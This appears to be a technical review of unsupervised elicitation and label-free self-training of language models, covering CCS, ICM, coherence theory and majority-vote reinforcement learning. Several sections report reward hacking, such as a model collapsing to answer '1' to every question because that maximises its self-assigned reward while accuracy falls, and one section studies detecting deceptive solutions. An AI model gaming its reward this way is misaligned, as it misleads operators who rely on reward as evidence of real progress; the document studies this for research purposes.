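Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, after correcting for a bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a classifier trained on labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

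The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the classifier both ways and reported the better result, which requires labels. They note that conjunctions could in principle show which end means "true" without labels, just as a conjunction reveals the inverted model in the table.

### Any yes-or-no property can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special status under this loss. Take any property h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Then

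$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0,$$

where the second equation holds because either h or 1 − h is 0. All 2ⁿ sets of answers therefore have a perfect loss.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find an arbitrary property. A weighted sum of internal states can't express every property, and the loss doesn't determine which of the expressible properties training will find. Farquhar and colleagues investigated this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of two copies of a review, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of both copies for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

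Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, 50%. In many of the 50 training runs, the classifier separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews perfectly. Detecting "Banana" alone would have violated the consistency term, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. The classifier must have learned a combination of the added word and the label.

A more realistic version of the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion, positive or negative, from someone called Alice. The classifier then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the classifier may only have detected whether the label repeated Alice's word.

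Consistency also seems to contribute little when CCS works. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each term of the CCS loss on its own, using Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS was 87–100% accurate. Accuracy was 81–100% with only the confidence term and 60–70% with only the consistency term. They found that the confidence term pulls the classifier towards directions in which the internal states vary most. Truth is often one of those directions, because the two texts in a contrast pair are nearly identical except that one is true. CCS can therefore find a different property if the internal states vary more with that property than with truth.

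### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to this problem by adding a requirement that the labels predict each other. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims true or false and gives the set the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I.$$

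P is the probability that a pretrained model, trained only to continue text, assigns to label $y_i$ for claim $x_i$, given the other claims and their labels. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

One of their examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false, but only four if exactly one claim in each pair must be true. Two of those four apply the same standard to both pairs, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. The first scores higher because it fits what the pretrained model has learned about the word "harmless".

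Checking every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and take the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

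The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of the same models trained on existing labels, and with CCS:

| Task | ICM | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
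| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

Each existing label for the third task was one human annotator's judgment, and ICM did better than those judgments. On the fourth task, people were right only 60% of the time.

Both parts of the score matter, but Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual prediction contributes most. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search almost always gave every claim in the third task the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. It rarely did this on TruthfulQA. The starting labels matter less, since accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately when all of them were wrong.

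ICM failed on a task designed to be impossible. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, where the better poem was defined as the only one that mentioned the sun. The model wasn't told this criterion, and ICM did no better than guessing. Judging poems by ordinary standards can also produce labels that predict each other, and nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. ICM can therefore bring out a concept that the model already associates with the question, but not a different one that the user has in mind.

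### Does pretraining make falsehoods improbable?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under a pretrained model,

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}),$$

where each answer $a_n$ depends on the ones before it. ICM's main term is similar, but makes each label depend on all the others.

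The most coherent set of answers may not contain the answers that are most probable individually. In one example, there is a 30% chance that a person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% is split equally between four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries, so each has a 17.5% chance. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, even though mayonnaise is the least likely burger sauce, at 30% against 35% for each alternative.

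Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence optimization is unlikely to settle on a conspiracy theory, because most such theories contradict the model's training text and so have a low joint probability. By the same argument, a mirrored map should score badly if the training text includes enough about sunrises and time zones. They leave open whether pretraining singles out one set of answers.

Their main theorem covers training on some labelled examples, with a penalty for sets of answers that are improbable under a chosen prior (here, a model's probabilities before this training). It gives a lower bound on accuracy, which is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that the true answers come from. They assume a pretrained model is the closest prior available. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that coherence beats other penalties.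 Their explanation of why coherence works when the training objective has no explicit term for labelled examples is a conjecture.

A related bound in the same work shows how weak the guarantee can be. With probability 1 − δ,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{4B + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where N is the number of labelled examples and B is −χ for the true answers. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the model gives each true answer a probability of about 93%, which adds 0.1 to B. Then B is 100. With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an accuracy of only 36%, which is worse than guessing. The theory gives a reason to use a pretrained model, but no useful assurance about the answers in a case like this.

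The argument about conspiracy theories depends on what the training text contains. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, where 50% would mean no preference. When all the errors of a given type followed one false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% came from differences in length. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

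So pretraining may not penalise a coherent falsehood that is as common as the truth. One false rule, constructed differently, was an exception, with 55.6% for the correct solution. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is evidence that truth can have an advantage, because those questions are about popular misconceptions. Large models may also have read many texts that correct these misconceptions.

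Qiu and colleagues also tested whether coherence can detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to difficult maths problems, and a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored them. Qwen gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much solutions to related problems raised each other's probability. The prompt asked for incorrect but convincing solutions and did not require them to share a false theory, which would make the deception harder to detect.

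### When another property is easier to detect than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods on a problem that knowing more facts may not solve. They did not run ICM itself, but they included a related method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples after reading its previous labels.

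In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered accuracy by less than 2.

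Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined many classifiers.

These results are compatible with Qiu and colleagues' argument, because labels that follow political leaning are mostly correct answers to a different question rather than a false theory about the world. A model that has read many statements labelled by party can easily predict the next label. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem even with richer consistency rules, because a model that can imitate people may also represent their beliefs, which can be as coherent as the truth.

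Some questions have no true answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, every unsupervised method they tested assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths.

They also tried adding a labelled training set from a much easier task (judging which of two numbers is larger) and combining the verdicts of many classifiers. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably.

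## Training on majority votes: agreement can rise while accuracy falls

ICM finishes labelling its claims before any training starts. Training on majority votes alternates between labelling and training, so the model's answer key changes as it learns. Two groups developed the method at about the same time in 2025. Zuo and colleagues call it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), and Shafayat and colleagues call it self-rewarded training (SRT). The steps are:

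1. Take a batch of unlabelled questions and sample n responses to each.
2. Extract the final answer from each response. Responses without a readable answer don't vote, and a question with no readable answers drops out.
3. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label and give each response its majority-vote reward, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.
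5. Repeat with the next batch and the updated model.

SRT samples 32 responses per question and scores each one by subtracting the average reward of the other 31 from its own reward. If 20 responses agree, each of them scores 1 − 19/31, or about 0.39, and each of the other 12 scores −20/31, or about −0.65. If all 32 agree, every response scores 0 and the question stops changing the model, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. TTRL samples 64 responses for the vote and trains on 32 of them. It also trains on the test questions, while the main SRT experiments train and test on different problems.

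### Why it works at first

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A vote over 32 sampled answers will almost always pick the correct one. Training then rewards correct responses, much as it would with a real label, and the model's accuracy on the question rises from 40% towards 100%.

If training only taught the model to give its initial majority answers, accuracy could rise no higher than the share of questions on which that majority was right. But when Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions from AMC, an American mathematics competition, its single-sample accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial majority accuracy. They attribute this to the answer key changing during training, since the model's votes improve as the model does.

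Training also helped on AIME 2024, a harder competition, even though only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the pseudo-label even when it was wrong. Those answers correctly received a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit", so 92% of the rewards were correct.

The 92% is only about five points better than giving every response a reward of 0, which would have been right about 87% of the time because the model started with an accuracy of about 13%. Rewards that are mostly correct can also train the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose 5 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 25 each give a different wrong answer. The rewards are right for 25 of the 32, but the update makes only the shared wrong answer more probable.

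Some of the early gain probably has little to do with reasoning. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have reached the limit before giving an answer. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, where most models gained little, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

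### The SRT experiment

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. They measured pass@1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, three competitions that were not in the training data.

| Training set | Problems | Best result, compared with using labels | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | about equal | collapsed after more than two passes |
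| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | about equal | held up for ten passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | about 75% of the final score | collapsed during the first pass |

At its best, the model trained on votes scored about twice as high as the original model, whichever of the three sets it had trained on. On DAPO, the hardest set, it matched the label-trained model early on but peaked between steps 400 and 600, while the label-trained model kept improving. At 16 problems per step, it had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 problems by then, so it began to fail on problems that were new to it.

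As accuracy began to fall, the self-assigned reward jumped, and so did the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. By step 1,200, the model was answering every question with a few stray words or symbols followed by the number 1. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, but the model wrote "espionage", a dash and 1.

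Always answering 1 earns the full reward on every question, even one the model has never seen, because the vote compares only responses to the same question. If all 32 responses are 1, the pseudo-label is 1 and every response matches it. A model that solved every problem correctly every time would earn the same reward, but learning the mathematics to do that is much harder than learning to repeat one answer.

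*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in other models. Accuracy often improved early and then fell sharply, until the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of questions, and even from one batch to the next.

An operator can detect this kind of collapse without labels by comparing answers to different questions. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct final answers in each batch, and the count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. They also tried to block the shortcut by excluding the answer from the update, so that training updated only the reasoning before it. With this change and a graded reward based on each answer's share of the votes, three models trained without collapsing, and their average scores came within 0.7 points of those from training with labels. These changes don't correct a wrong majority, but the results suggest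 that much of the damage comes from learning the answer directly.

A collapsed model can still reason correctly before giving a wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a run in which Qwen2.5-3B trained on science problems, improved for a while and collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses received the full reward. A reader could have caught these errors without an answer key, because each final answer contradicts the working above it.

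### Agreement on wrong answers

Training can also stall while the model gives different answers to different questions, many of them wrong. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tracked the majority share, the fraction of responses that give the most common answer. The majority share rose much faster than in a run with correct labels and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off around step 125 and finished at 22.1%, up from 7.5%, while the run with labels reached 62.7%.

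The label-trained model was trained on the answers to its own test, so its 62.7% score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The score does show that the other model stopped improving because it lacked correct answers to learn from, not because it couldn't learn them. Yang and colleagues dispute the "lucky hit" explanation on these grounds. They argue that rewarding agreement makes the model settle quickly on an answer, whether or not it is correct.

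The two accounts may describe different stages of training. While wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the pseudo-label and correctly receive a reward of 0. As the answers converge, fewer differ from it. Once all the responses to a question agree, they all receive 1, which is correct only if their shared answer is right.

### Other rewards also rise and fall

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no labels. One was the majority vote, and the other four measured the model's confidence in its own output.

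| Reward | What earns it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | final answers that agree | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | word probabilities far from uniform | slow decline |
| Probability | a high probability for the whole response | very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | low average uncertainty about the next word | repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | a high average log-probability per word | repetitive text |

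The reward formulas explain these failures. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003, so the model learns to write short responses. The two entropy rewards average over the response instead, and a model can improve its average by repeating a phrase to which it assigns high probability.

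Accuracy rose and then fell under all five methods. Training on majority votes at first matched or exceeded the accuracy of training with labels. He et al. varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

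They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of such rewards, not an engineering problem. Their comparison of models leaves some room for doubt. Under majority voting, the rewards of Llama 3.1 8B had become almost entirely wrong by step 40, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. But for a Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct for the whole run. That model might have collapsed with more training, but nobody has observed this.

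*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also found that whether majority votes help depends on earlier training on written reasoning. They didn't help the standard chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. They did help the base version after it was trained on worked solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems, and they helped more if it was first trained on a large amount of mathematical text. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this method uses labels before the label-free training begins.

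He and colleagues propose choosing between models by how long they take to collapse. They train each candidate on majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with labels. They say that this test needs no labels, but they define a correct reward as one that matches the reward a true label would have given, so detecting the collapse would require labels.

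### Small training sets and wrong majorities

He and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, always training for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with every set of 512 or more, reward rose while accuracy fell. The result held when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and improved accuracy on both that test and AIME 2024.

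They therefore consider it safe to train on a small test set before answering it, as TTRL does. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on AIME 2024 either. They suggest that the model soon agrees with itself on all 30 problems and has nothing more to learn from them, whereas a large set keeps supplying new problems where it can gain by answering more uniformly. But a model can avoid collapse and still get most of the problems wrong, as it did in the run that stalled at 22%.

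Training on wrong majorities can even improve accuracy on other problems. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong and agreement was still increasing, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. This may be because the model still learned general habits, such as finishing its working and stating a clear answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* considers whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch have a component in common. If they don't, they may do little harm to accuracy on other problems.

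In a smaller test, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong answers. The model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. This is weaker evidence because the model had already corrected itself on those two problems in an earlier experiment, when it trained on them without labels, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

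*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a theory of why large problem sets are more dangerous. In the theory, a model has one parameter for each problem and one shared parameter, such as a general preference for the number 1, that moves all the answers in the same direction. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training, while every problem pushes on the shared parameter. When N is small, each problem settles on its own answer before the shared preference can grow. A larger N slows this settling and gives the preference time to take over.

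In simulations with two possible answers and three samples per problem, the model collapsed when

$$\lambda^2 N G \gtrsim 2.6,$$

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each answer and G is larger when the model is less certain at the start. If each problem's preferred answer starts with a probability of 62%, G is about 0.51. With λ = 0.1, the critical number of problems is then about 500, and doubling λ cuts it to about 130. Above a starting probability of about 79%, this simple model never collapses.

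The theory doesn't predict the threshold He and colleagues found, because the value of λ here is only an illustration. But Ding also tested the mechanism in a small neural network of the kind language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Forecasts of whether individual runs would collapse were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

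Shafayat and colleagues' attempts to prevent collapse fit this account. They trained on the third of DAPO with the highest majority shares, which they could select without labels, and saw no collapse in three passes. This subset has about 5,800 problems, far more than 512, so size alone doesn't determine whether training collapses. They also tried fixed pseudo-labels, taken from a single vote by the original model before training. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1. Training was stable and the model was about as accurate as with changing votes, but a wrong pseudo-label stays wrong however much the model improves.

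### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a small labelled set. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, for this set. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.

This takes about a hundredth of the labels that ordinary training on DAPO would need, but the method is no longer label-free. The operator also can't use the reward to decide when to stop, since it rises while the model improves and keeps rising while the model gets worse. In the DAPO run, the sudden jumps in reward and KL divergence would have given a warning without labels, but a slow decline may give none.

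A small labelled set can also miss a slow decline. If a model with 40% accuracy answers each of 174 problems once, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so a collapse would be noticeable but a loss of two or three points would not. Sampling more answers per problem and comparing checkpoints on the same problems both narrow the margin.

Published results can hide this dependence on labels. When a competing method collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues reported its score at the best checkpoint, which they chose using labelled problems. This choice favours the competing method, but an operator without labels wouldn't know which checkpoint to keep.

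Shafayat and colleagues want self-training to work eventually on problems that no human can solve. Those problems would have no known answers to set aside, so the operator would have to use easier problems for the labelled set and assume that accuracy on the hard ones peaks at the same training step. The tests on which the peaks coincided were all mathematics competitions with known answers.

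## How a wrong answer becomes fixed during training

Average accuracy does not show what happens to individual questions. Training on majority votes gradually moves nearly all of the model's probability for a question onto one answer, which may be wrong, until further votes no longer change it. This state is called lock-in.

### Three votes on one question

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and correctly 40% of the time. With three samples, the wrong answer wins the vote if it appears two or three times, which has a probability of

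$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

If all three samples agree, they receive the same reward and the model doesn't change. If they split two to one, the update multiplies the odds in favour of the winning answer by a fixed factor that depends on the learning rate. Take a factor of 1.25. The odds in favour of the wrong answer start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5:

| Samples | Probability | Odds afterwards | Wrong answer's probability afterwards |
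|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong | 21.6% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Two wrong, one correct | 43.2% | 1.875 | 65% |
| One wrong, two correct | 28.8% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Three correct | 6.4% | 1.5 | 60% |

The wrong answer gains more often than it loses, so its lead grows on average, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. With a label, every split vote would have favoured the correct answer.

If p is the wrong answer's probability, the logarithm of its odds changes on average by

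$$\ln 1.25 \times 3p(1-p) \times (2p-1)$$

per step. Here 3p(1 − p) is the probability of a split vote, and 2p − 1 is the share of split votes that the wrong answer wins minus the share it loses. Applying this average change at every step gives:

| Steps | Wrong answer's probability | Wins the next vote | Next vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 65% | 28% |
| 10 | 70% | 78% | 37% |
| 20 | 81% | 91% | 54% |
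| 30 | 89% | 96% | 70% |
| 40 | 92% | 98% | 79% |
| 60 | 96% | 99% | 88% |

The average push is strongest at a probability of 79% and then weakens, because split votes become rare. By step 60, the correct answer wins only about one vote in 200.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up always giving it. The proof assumes that the vote always picks the most likely answer, but in the example the vote initially picks the other answer 35.2% of the time. The theorem is therefore a good guide when one answer is far ahead, but it can't be used to predict the outcome when two answers start close together.

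### A race between two close answers

A few lucky votes at the start can put the runner-up ahead, and from then on the average push works in its favour. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how often this happens. If every answer has its own adjustable parameter, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\;\bar\sigma}\right),$$

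and the approximation becomes exact as the training steps get smaller. The symbols mean:

- $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap, the logarithm of the leader's odds against the runner-up. In the example it is ln 1.5, or 0.405.
- $\eta$ is the effective step size, the learning rate multiplied by a measure of how strongly the model's parameters move the gap.
- $\bar\sigma$ measures how much randomness the votes add over the whole race. It depends on the number of samples and the starting probabilities. For three samples and two answers it is 2/3.
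- $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds x. It is 50% at x = 0, 16% at x = 1 and 2% at x = 2.

A factor of 1.25 per split vote corresponds to η ≈ 0.5, which gives the correct answer a chance of Φᶜ(0.86), or 20%. An exact calculation for this small example gives 19%. The formula also shows how the chance depends on the start and on the learning rate:

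| Wrong answer's initial probability | Correct answer wins | With a tenth of the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 39% |
| 55% | 34% | 9% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Training in smaller steps makes the answer that starts with the most votes more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. Smaller steps average out the randomness in individual votes, so a correct answer that starts behind is less likely to overtake it.

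The outcome is usually settled long before lock-in. Hwang and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs from a starting point where the runner-up wins 30% of the time. In 90% of the runs, the last lead change came long before half the runs had locked in.

### How the other answers shift the race

In a real model, the answers share parameters, so an update that makes option F less likely also changes the scores of options B and D. Suppose B and D lead a ten-option question. As they collect most of the votes, training lowers the scores of the other eight options. If D shares more parameters with those eight than B does, these updates lower D's score too, even when B and D win equally often.

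Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. They measure it before training with a table of numbers, the kernel, which records how far a push on each answer's score moves every other score. The formula then becomes

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B_K}{\sqrt{\eta}\;\bar\sigma_K}\right),$$

where $B_K$ is the total spillover into the gap over the race and $\bar\sigma_K$ is the noise constant recalculated for that kernel. A negative $B_K$ helps the runner-up. In one three-answer example, the third answer starts at 20% and the runner-up wins on average whenever the initial gap is below 0.084. A leader at 41% would therefore tend to lose to a runner-up at 39%.

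Spillover doesn't shrink with the learning rate, while the noise does. At small learning rates it can therefore decide the race almost by itself.

### Predicting the winner before training

Hwang and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they chose 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. In the main experiment, each run trained the model on one question until it gave one letter a probability of 95%.

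Before each run, they measured the kernel and simulated the race 2,000 times with that kernel held fixed. They compared the resulting forecasts with a statistical model that used the initial gap, the largest probability and the spread of the answers. That model had an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to outcomes of the training runs. The table gives Brier scores for predicting whether the initial leader would win, on runs where the simulation left some doubt:

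| Model | Runs | Simulation | Fitted statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

The simple formula without spillover failed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it scored between 0.241 and 0.295, about as badly as always predicting 50%. The formula with spillover came within about 0.002 of the simulation, as long as the same two letters stayed in the lead. A check before training identifies most of the races that a third letter might win. The simulation's probabilities ranked the runs better than they estimated exact chances. They were too extreme for the two small models and not extreme enough for the 7-billion-parameter model.

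On 113 of the 500 questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's leading letter was wrong and its runner-up was correct. The correct letter won 19% of the runs on these questions with 4 votes per step, 15% with 8 or 16 votes, and 12% with 32. Using more votes per step made it harder for the correct answer to overtake the wrong one, as the theory predicts.

Once a letter reached 95%, no other letter overtook it on any of the 1,792 decided questions, even though the researchers kept training on some questions for 300 steps. The 1,792 total comes from 14 sets of 64 questions, each trained with two different optimizers, so it counts every question at least twice.

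Single-letter answers leave out much of what happens in ordinary self-training. Their options are fixed, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can produce an answer it has never given before and can use a method learned on one problem to solve another. Zuo and colleagues' small model ended well above its initial majority accuracy, so training must have overturned some wrong majorities. Hwang and colleagues also left out the penalty for drifting from the original model and the usual limit on the size of an update. They showed that lock-in can be permanent in the simplest case, but nobody has shown how often it is permanent for long written answers.

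### How questions pull each other

Questions share parameters too, so a vote on one question can change the answer to another. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, an update on one question moved another question's gap almost 30% as much as that question's own update did. When they trained on 64 questions together, a question's own votes accounted for only 8% of the total push on its gap. The answer that led at the start then won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on the same questions separately.

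The other questions may simply favour a particular letter rather than correct mistakes. That would fit with the winners within a set agreeing with each other more often than in separate runs.

Ding explains how such a preference can spread until it determines the answer to every question. Suppose a model answers Yes 60% of the time on half of a large set of yes-or-no questions, and No 60% of the time on the other half. Three-sample votes push the first half towards Yes and the second half towards No with equal strength, so the pushes on any shared parameter cancel out.

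Now suppose a chance run of votes makes Yes one percentage point more likely on every question. The probability of Yes is now 61% on the first half of the questions, and the probability of No is 59% on the second half. The formula 3p(1 − p)(2p − 1) shows that the push towards Yes grows from 0.144 to 0.157, while the push towards No falls to 0.131. The shared parameter therefore moves further towards Yes, which widens the difference between the two pushes again.

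The effect reverses for confident questions, where the two halves lean at more than 79%, which is again the turning point. At 90%, the same shift makes the push towards Yes 0.201 and the push towards No 0.229, so the shared preference fades.

With a larger training set, questions take longer to pass that turning point, so the shared preference has more time to grow. With N questions, it grows in that time by a factor of

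$$e^{\lambda^2 N G},$$

where λ and G have the same meanings as in Ding's condition for collapse. With λ = 0.1 and questions that start at 62%, a small chance preference grows 1.7-fold with 100 questions, 13-fold with 500 and about 170-fold with 1,000. Larger batches reduce the initial chance preference, but they raise the critical number of questions only slightly because of this exponential growth.

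The model leaves out an effect that can protect against collapse. When a network learns to be more decisive on one question, it may also become more decisive on others, favouring each question's own answer. Ding found that this protection can weaken as training changes the network, which is one reason forecasts made at the start underestimated collapse.

Ding also tried adding a bonus for batches with varied answers. The bonus suppressed the uniform preference for one answer, but in the small network another shared pattern replaced it and accuracy still fell. A collapsing model may therefore still give a healthy-looking mix of answers.

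### Rewarding rare answers

An exploration bonus is meant to prevent lock-in on each question by rewarding answers that the model seldom gives. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large the bonus must be.

Suppose the model is close to lock-in, and 31 of 32 samples give the majority answer. Now add to the majority-vote reward a bonus of c times the negative logarithm of each answer's share of the samples. The lone answer receives c ln 32, and each majority answer receives 1 + c ln(32/31). The lone answer has the higher reward if

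$$c > \frac{1}{\ln 31} \approx 0.29.$$

For G samples the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1). Below it, training still favours the majority answer, however long it runs.

The threshold also depends on when training adds the bonus. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. This magnifies the gap between majority and minority answers when nearly all samples agree. A bonus added after the division isn't magnified, so it needs a coefficient two to three times as large.

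Stronger exploration is not always enough to undo a lead that already exists. For a related reward and a method that pulls all answers towards equal probability, Hwang and Hwang found three regimes:

- With weak exploration, the model always settles on a leading answer.
- With strong exploration, it always spreads its probability over many answers.
- In between, the outcome depends on where it starts.

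With ten possible answers, the two boundaries are at coefficients of 0.10 and 0.28. If one answer starts at 20% probability and the other nine are equally likely, a coefficient of 0.18 keeps it from taking over. Once that answer reaches 50%, preventing this requires a coefficient of 0.28. Exploration therefore needs a smaller coefficient early in training. Raising the sampling temperature changes how quickly the model collapses but not whether it does.

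They also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes which answers are more likely than others. In the example with the wrong answer at 60%, such exploration can keep the model producing the correct answer some of the time, but it can't make the correct answer the most likely one.

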